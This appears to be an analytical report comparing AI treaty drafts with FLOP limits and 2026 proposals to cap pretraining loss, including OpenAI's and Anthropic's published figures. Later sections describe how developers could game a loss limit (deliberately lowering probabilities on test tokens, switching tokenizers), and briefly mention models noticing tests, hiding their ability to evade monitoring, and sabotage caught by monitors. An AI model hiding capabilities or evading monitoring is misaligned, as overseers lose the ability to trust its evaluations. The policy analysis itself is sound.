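This could work well against most countries. If Washington and Beijing agreed that a third state had broken the rules, they could decide the case within days. But the draft does not require a council member to step aside when it is accused, so the council could not rule against either power, just as the Standing Consultative Commission could not rule against either of its own members. The draft also does not define "proactive". If finding a violation is not a proactive decision, the text gives no voting rule for it.

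When the two powers disagree, the outcome depends on the question:

| Question | Result if the United States and China disagree |
|---|---|
| May a declared run above 10^22 FLOP begin? | No |
| May a new technique join the whitelist? | No |
| Does an emergency change to a limit last beyond 30 days? | No |
| May inspectors visit a suspected secret site? | No |
| Has one of them broken the agreement? | No finding |

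The first two results favour caution, since training waits until both governments are satisfied, while the last two favour the accused. A government that declares its training would therefore face its rival's veto, but its own veto would protect it if it insisted it had nothing to declare. This gives each side a reason to argue that its work falls outside the definition of a training run.

The emergency power deals with sudden discoveries. If waiting would endanger security, the director-general can immediately change the FLOP limits, the permitted size of chip clusters or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lasts 30 days and then needs the council's approval. It is unclear whether a member can veto it during those 30 days. The general rule gives each member a veto over all the technical body's decisions, but the emergency clause mentions the veto only when describing what happens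 afterwards. The draft also does not prevent the director-general from reissuing the same change on the 31st day.

A more important inconsistency concerns changes to ordinary definitions. Article III lets the technical body "propose" changes, which suggests that nothing happens until the council agrees, but Article XIV lets it "change" definitions subject to a veto, so a new definition would take effect unless somebody objected. The Article XIV procedure would be much better at preventing disputes. The technical body could announce, for instance, that all post-training of one model within a year counts as a single run. Washington and Beijing would probably let many such rulings stand, because vetoing a dull technical rule takes some effort and looks suspicious.

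Scher and colleagues borrowed language from the ABM Treaty on satellites and other means of observation, and Article X of their draft bans "deliberate concealment measures" that impede verification. A company that moved its cooling equipment indoors to reduce noise would also hide one of the clearest signs of a data centre. Satellites could not show why the company moved it, the same problem that arose in the Cold War with the American silo shelters. Deleting "deliberate" would help, because a violation would no longer depend on the reason for the concealment.

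### From a disputed reading to the use of force

Under the ABM Treaty, a party injured by a violation could do little except complain, suspend the treaty or withdraw. Article XII of the MIRI draft adds "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. A government may take them if there is "credible evidence" that someone is working towards superintelligence in violation of the agreement. It does not need the council's permission, but the council reviews the action.

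Whether the 20 small runs are legal depends on the meaning of "run". On the company's reading, each is a separate run below 10^22 FLOP, so none required approval or any other supervision. On its rival's reading, they are one post-training process of 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is illegal and which the technical body never authorized. The presumption in Article II then applies, so the rival must assume that the company was trying to build superintelligence, and the work could be grounds for an attack.

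The draft requires Protective Actions to be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, a government should first try measures such as sanctions. It must also publish its reasons and the conditions under which it would stop. A strike over a training run of 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, a tiny amount compared with the compute used to train the leading models, would be hard to defend as proportionate. The targeted government also promises not to retaliate against an action that meets these requirements, but it is unlikely to agree that the bombing of its data centre met them.

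Scher and colleagues reply that states will defend themselves whatever a treaty provides, and that explicit rules make deterrence clearer and misuse less likely. They chose short deadlines hoping that governments would wait for a ruling before acting. That is a fair argument about violations by third countries, but in a dispute between the United States and China, the two-member council could not rule unless one of them gave way.

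Leaving would also be harder than leaving the ABM Treaty was in 2002. Article XV of the draft repeats that treaty's wording on "extraordinary events" and "supreme interests" but doubles the notice period to 12 months. The departing country would have to disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment or remove them from its territory, and it would remain subject to Protective Actions afterwards. The lack of a neutral body to hear disputes over the draft's wording therefore matters more, because a government that lost such a dispute could not easily leave.

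### How other proposals set their limits

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals, four of which set limits in FLOP. Besides the MIRI draft, these are *Building the Pause Button* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre. The strict limits differ by a factor of 1,000:

| Proposal | Bans training above | Regulates training above | Post-training |
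|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | Banned above 10^23 FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | No figure | No separate limit |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence for changes that increase capability |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | No separate limit |

A training run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP would be 50 times the limit proposed by Scher and colleagues and five times the limit proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues, but the proposals by Aguirre and by Miotti and colleagues would allow it with a licence.

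Earlier proposals also differed on where regulation should begin. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) found proposed thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. They also noted disagreement over whether to count only pretraining or to include post-training and the computation used to run a model. Two treaties with the same threshold could therefore ban different projects. Most drafters expected to revise their thresholds as algorithms improved, and one proposal had the parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to do so.

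Miotti and colleagues' rule on post-training would cover the three runs of 6 × 10^22 FLOP because it applies to any change that makes a model more capable, however little computation the change takes. But governments would then have to agree on what "more capable" means, which is much harder to establish than a FLOP count.

Two of the proposals also limit computing speed. Miotti and colleagues would ban computing above 10^19 operations per second, a speed at which a cluster would need about three years to perform 10^27 operations. Aguirre would set the limit at 10^20, which would cut that time to about four months. Under a speed limit, nobody has to decide whether chips are pretraining a model, practising tasks or writing data, or whether two runs count as one. But the limit also restricts ordinary use of AI, and a developer could divide its work among several slower clusters. The parties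 would then need to define a cluster, which the MIRI draft does partly by the speed of the connections between chips.

Low limits are harder to check. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can find most facilities with the power of 10,000 H100 chips, unless someone is hiding them. A facility with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container and has no noticeable cooling equipment outside. By Scher and colleagues' figures, such a container could reach their limit for post-training in about 12 days and their limit for all training in about four months. It would take more than 300 years to reach 10^27 FLOP. Under the strictest draft, governments would often have to establish that a run took place before they could argue about how to classify it, as with the zero-yield rule for nuclear tests.

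## Limits based on pretraining loss, November and December 2026

FLOP limits restrict the computation that goes into a model, regardless of how good the model turns out to be. On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that developers agree on limits based partly on how well a model predicts text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026) published OpenAI's figures as a first step, even though they gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood. Twelve days later, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with Anthropic's figures and explained why he thought this measure would make a poor limit by itself.

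### How pretraining loss works

A tester measures pretraining loss by giving a model text it has not trained on. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" as an example. Given "I really like", the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the tester looks up the probability of "chocolate". The tester repeats this for each token in the text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results.

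If a model gave probabilities of 80%, 50% and 25% to the correct tokens in a three-token text, the negative logarithms would be 0.22, 0.69 and 1.39, and the loss would be their average, 0.77. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, here about 2.15, which is roughly the uncertainty of a choice between two equally likely tokens.

A good predictor can also compress text, because a program needs very little space to record a token to which the model gave a high probability. Pachocki describes pretraining as training a compressor, and most of the field's other methods as ways of "harnessing" the resulting intelligence.

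### Pachocki's figures and proposal

OpenAI measured 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists several of the results. The last column is e^(−loss), the geometric average of the probabilities that a model gave to the correct tokens.

| Model or range | Pretraining loss | Average probability of the correct token |
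|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

Pachocki extrapolated the last row from recent progress and does not know what the new abilities will be. He also expects safety checks to be less reliable by then, because he thinks the main forms of auditing will degrade further and models will get better at noticing when someone is testing them. Developers now rely heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers.

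David Manheim (2026) quotes the proposal in full in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Developers would adopt "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" and commit not to cross the first one until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached "a certain concrete milestone". After reaching it, they would set the next limit. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors.

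He did not give a figure for the first limit. An obvious candidate is 0.70, the upper end of his range. A model would cross that limit by scoring below it.

### The case for a loss limit

A limit based on pretraining loss accounts for better training methods, while a FLOP limit does not. Suppose one developer trains a model with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, and another uses a method three times as efficient to reach the same loss with 5 × 10^25 FLOP. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would cover only the first model, but a loss limit would cover both models or neither.

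Gains of this kind seem to be large. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that the 2026 Claude models that stayed below 10^26 FLOP included some that advanced the frontier, and that many used far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes an employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, who argued in a personal capacity, and for the same reason, that perplexity is a much better guide than compute alone.

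Pachocki's chart cannot show how much of OpenAI's own progress came from efficiency, because it plots loss against dates. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOP instead of dates.

A loss limit would also avoid many of the arguments about which operations to count. If synthetic data, a teacher model or an enlarged older model helped the new model predict text, its loss would be lower, and nobody would have to decide whether the FLOP used to produce them count toward the new model's total. A developer could test the model at intervals during pretraining and stop before it crossed the limit. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also points out that loss has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

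The old question of when pretraining ends would remain. Continued pretraining on computer code should make a model better at predicting code, so a developer near the limit would prefer to report the loss from before that stage, while a rival would want the loss from after it.

### Private code

OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own code. Some code is full of repeated patterns and easy to predict, so the company with the better model could report the higher loss. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, only the slopes of the two companies' curves are directly comparable, not the numbers themselves.

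Private code is useful because a model is unlikely to have seen it in training, but outsiders cannot examine it, and OpenAI concedes that its sample is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of OpenAI's curve might be an artefact of the measurement. He also objected that recent models train more heavily on code, which would lower their loss on code in particular.

Some evidence counts against the second worry. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured 19 open-weight models on code, web pages and a mixture of other texts, all newer than the models' training data. The three sets of results correlated strongly, and Ivanov's main finding hardly changed with the choice of text. OpenAI's models may differ from these open ones, though.

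Larsen, Lifland and Westover think a third party could fairly easily assemble a shared dataset for all the leading companies (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, 2026). Either the company or the third party would still have to run the test. If the third party hands over the text, the company could train its model to do badly on it, since a limit gives companies a reason to score worse. If the third party runs the test, the company has to trust an outsider with access to its raw pretrained model, which it normally keeps to itself.

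### The same compression with two different scores

A tokenizer is the program that splits text into tokens, and each developer has its own. Suppose two developers test their models on the same 1,000-byte text, and each model's total error is 200 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. The first developer's tokenizer splits the text into 250 tokens and the second's into 320.

| | First developer | Second developer |
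|---|---|---|
| Total error | 200 nats | 200 nats |
| Tokens | 250 | 320 |
| Loss per token | 0.80 | 0.625 |
| Crossed a limit of 0.70 per token? | No | Yes |
| Loss per byte | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The two models compress the text equally well, but only the second has crossed the limit. The first developer would have to cut its model's total error to 175 nats to reach 0.70 nats per token, while the second would reach that level at 224 nats, with a clearly worse model.

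On the day OpenAI published its proposal, Manheim pointed out that Anthropic's tokenizer uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a simple per-token comparison would make Anthropic's models look much closer to any limit. Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam of OpenAI quickly replied that the company had not made a specific proposal and that adjusting for tokenizers was easy. Manheim's complaint was that a company acting in good faith should not leave its rivals to explain why its rule needs adjusting to be fair.

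OpenAI's defence is the stronger one here. Pachocki asked for a measure that works across companies and mentioned "other measurements", and his colleagues accepted the correction at once. But until someone makes the correction, the range of 0.68 to 0.70 is well defined only for OpenAI's models on OpenAI's code.

Dividing by bytes removes the difference, because the number of bytes depends on how a computer stores the text, not on how a model splits it. Both developers then score 0.20. Ivanov also adjusted the scores to make them independent of the tokenizer, so the method already works on real models. The parties would need to specify the text, how it is stored and how much of it a model may read before each prediction, since a model usually predicts better with more context.

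The adjustment matters even for slopes, because changes in loss per token are not comparable between the two developers, though percentage changes are. If both cut their total error by 10%, to 180 nats, the first one's loss per token falls by 0.08 and the second's by 0.0625.

The choice of tokenizer also matters when comparing one company's models over time. OpenAI switched to a larger tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase notes a concern that Pachocki's chart may not correct for this. A larger tokenizer usually splits text into fewer tokens, which raises the loss per token, so an uncorrected chart could understate the progress between those two models. A developer could use the same effect to escape a limit. A model with a total error of 172.5 nats over 250 tokens scores 0.69 and has crossed the limit. If the developer retrained it with a tokenizer that needed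 only 240 tokens for the same text, and the total error stayed the same, it would score 0.72.

### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called Pachocki's article a valuable contribution and described loss as "an excellent research tool". He thought loss had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit: it leaves out reinforcement learning, developers can manipulate it, and a limit on it could push them towards riskier methods.

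For the first point Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with Anthropic's own index of overall ability. oaoage gives the figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. A limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have similar losses but score 130, 133 and 140. OpenAI could dispute an index that Anthropic designed, but it would be hard to argue that o3 was no better than GPT-4o.

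Reinforcement learning explains much of the difference. The loss also leaves out the benefit of reasoning when the model is used, since OpenAI found that letting a model write a chain of thought does not reduce its perplexity. This makes the measure steadier, because a developer cannot change the score by giving the model longer to think. But it also means the loss does not measure the model as customers use it, with reasoning switched on.

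Kaplan's objection applies to FLOP limits too. For the open models with published figures, reinforcement learning accounted for around half a percent of the FLOP, so it would add very little to the total even under a rule that counted every operation.

The worry about riskier methods is that a limit covering only pretraining will lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, where Kaplan sees a greater danger that a model's behaviour will depart from what people intended. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

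Ivanov's study provides a rough estimate of how much progress would continue under a limit on pretraining loss. Among the open models, ability at a fixed loss rose by 6.9 points a year on an index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of the pace would have continued with no improvement in loss (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). Ivanov concludes that a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result carries over to the leading closed models, which is far from certain. Companies that could no longer improve their pretraining would presumably work harder on other ways to improve their models.

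Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that reinforcement learning and other post-training could turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher. That researcher could probably build even more capable systems despite the limit.

Kaplan proposed tracking three other things alongside loss: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to the dangers that Pachocki and Kaplan both want to control, but they are harder to measure. A company would have to estimate how fast its research would have gone without AI, and rivals could easily dispute the estimate. A model that detects it is being tested might also hide its ability to evade monitoring.

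They disagreed less than it first appears, since Pachocki had already listed progress outside pretraining as a problem with his proposal, and Kaplan wanted to keep loss as one measure among several. Both also had something to gain, because a limit per token would have bound Anthropic first, and a limit on ability after all training would cover the reinforcement learning behind OpenAI models such as o3.

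### Raising the loss on purpose

Developers normally try to lower the loss, but a company near the limit would want to raise it without making the model less useful. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It might be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would assign zero probability to any token containing that letter.

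A much smaller change would be enough to meet a limit. If a model had an average loss of 0.69 nats per token on a 250-token text, the developer could raise the average to 0.71 by lowering the probability of one correct token from 50% to about 0.3%, which would add about 5 nats to the total loss. Kaplan likewise argued that a company could make the number worse while barely reducing the model's ability.

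Manheim agreed that deliberate sabotage would be easy but thought loss harder to game than most alternatives. Larsen and colleagues expect auditors to catch the cruder tricks. Auditors could read the training code and data, then briefly train the model further to see whether hidden abilities reappeared.

Changes that a company might make for good reasons are harder to judge. It could train a model to predict several tokens at once instead of one, or train it on synthetic data that made it better at reasoning but worse at predicting ordinary code. Either change could raise the loss without weakening the model. A rule against "gaming" would depend on the developer's purpose, much as the 1972 ban on "deliberate" concealment did, and the training code might look the same whether or not the developer was honest.

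### How soon a model might reach 0.70

The choice of a limit also depends on how quickly loss is falling. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after a break in February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the new rate, compared with 2.7 years at the old one.

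OpenAI's data clearly show the acceleration, but it may not last. In a LessWrong comment, *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then solved the problem. On this account, a model released around March 2026 combined two years of improvements, OpenAI could then quickly use computing power it already had, and much of the fall was catching up. gw presents this as the default explanation, not a certain one, and it fits the flat stretch in OpenAI's figures between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

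METR researchers have also tried to explain why two indices of ability did not show the same break. In a note of 5 December, summarized in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), they hypothesized that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. The steep fall in loss did not bring an equally sharp change in measured ability, so reaching 0.70 may matter less than a reader of OpenAI's chart would expect.

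At the new rate, Pachocki's whole range, from 0.70 down to 0.68, covers about seven weeks of progress. With a small test sample, two honest testers could easily disagree about whether a model was inside it. A rule would need to state a margin of error, as the European guidelines on counting FLOP do.

Rivals might also not know that a model exists. OpenAI and Anthropic published charts that include models they had not released. Anthropic's three unreleased models date from August, September and November 2026, and the November model had a much lower loss than the earlier two. A limit that applied only to released models would not cover these, but a limit on training would depend on companies disclosing them.

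### Unused progress and the condition for moving on

During a pause, researchers could keep finding better training methods without using them. Larsen and colleagues call this stock of unused ideas an overhang. If someone stole the ideas, or a company broke the agreement, model capabilities could jump quickly back towards the old trend. Larsen and colleagues would therefore prefer a rule that also restricted research on pretraining methods. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Manheim, preferred limits on compute for a similar reason.

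Larsen and colleagues still support a limit on loss. They argue that nearly every way of slowing AI leaves some kind of overhang, and that a pause is harmful only if the later catch-up outweighs the time gained. They also think companies could amend a flawed standard once they had one.

The condition for lifting a limit would be harder to agree on than the number. Suppose OpenAI builds a monitor that reads a model's internal activity and catches 95% of the sabotage attempts in OpenAI's tests. OpenAI could announce that it had reached the milestone. Anthropic could answer that the monitor fails on Anthropic's models, and that "our ability to understand and monitor AI behavior" means the whole industry's ability. Pachocki wants the standard to state concretely what developers must achieve, which would help, but Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe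 to resume. Larsen and colleagues favour the limit if a reasonable third party adjudicates, but Pachocki did not name one.
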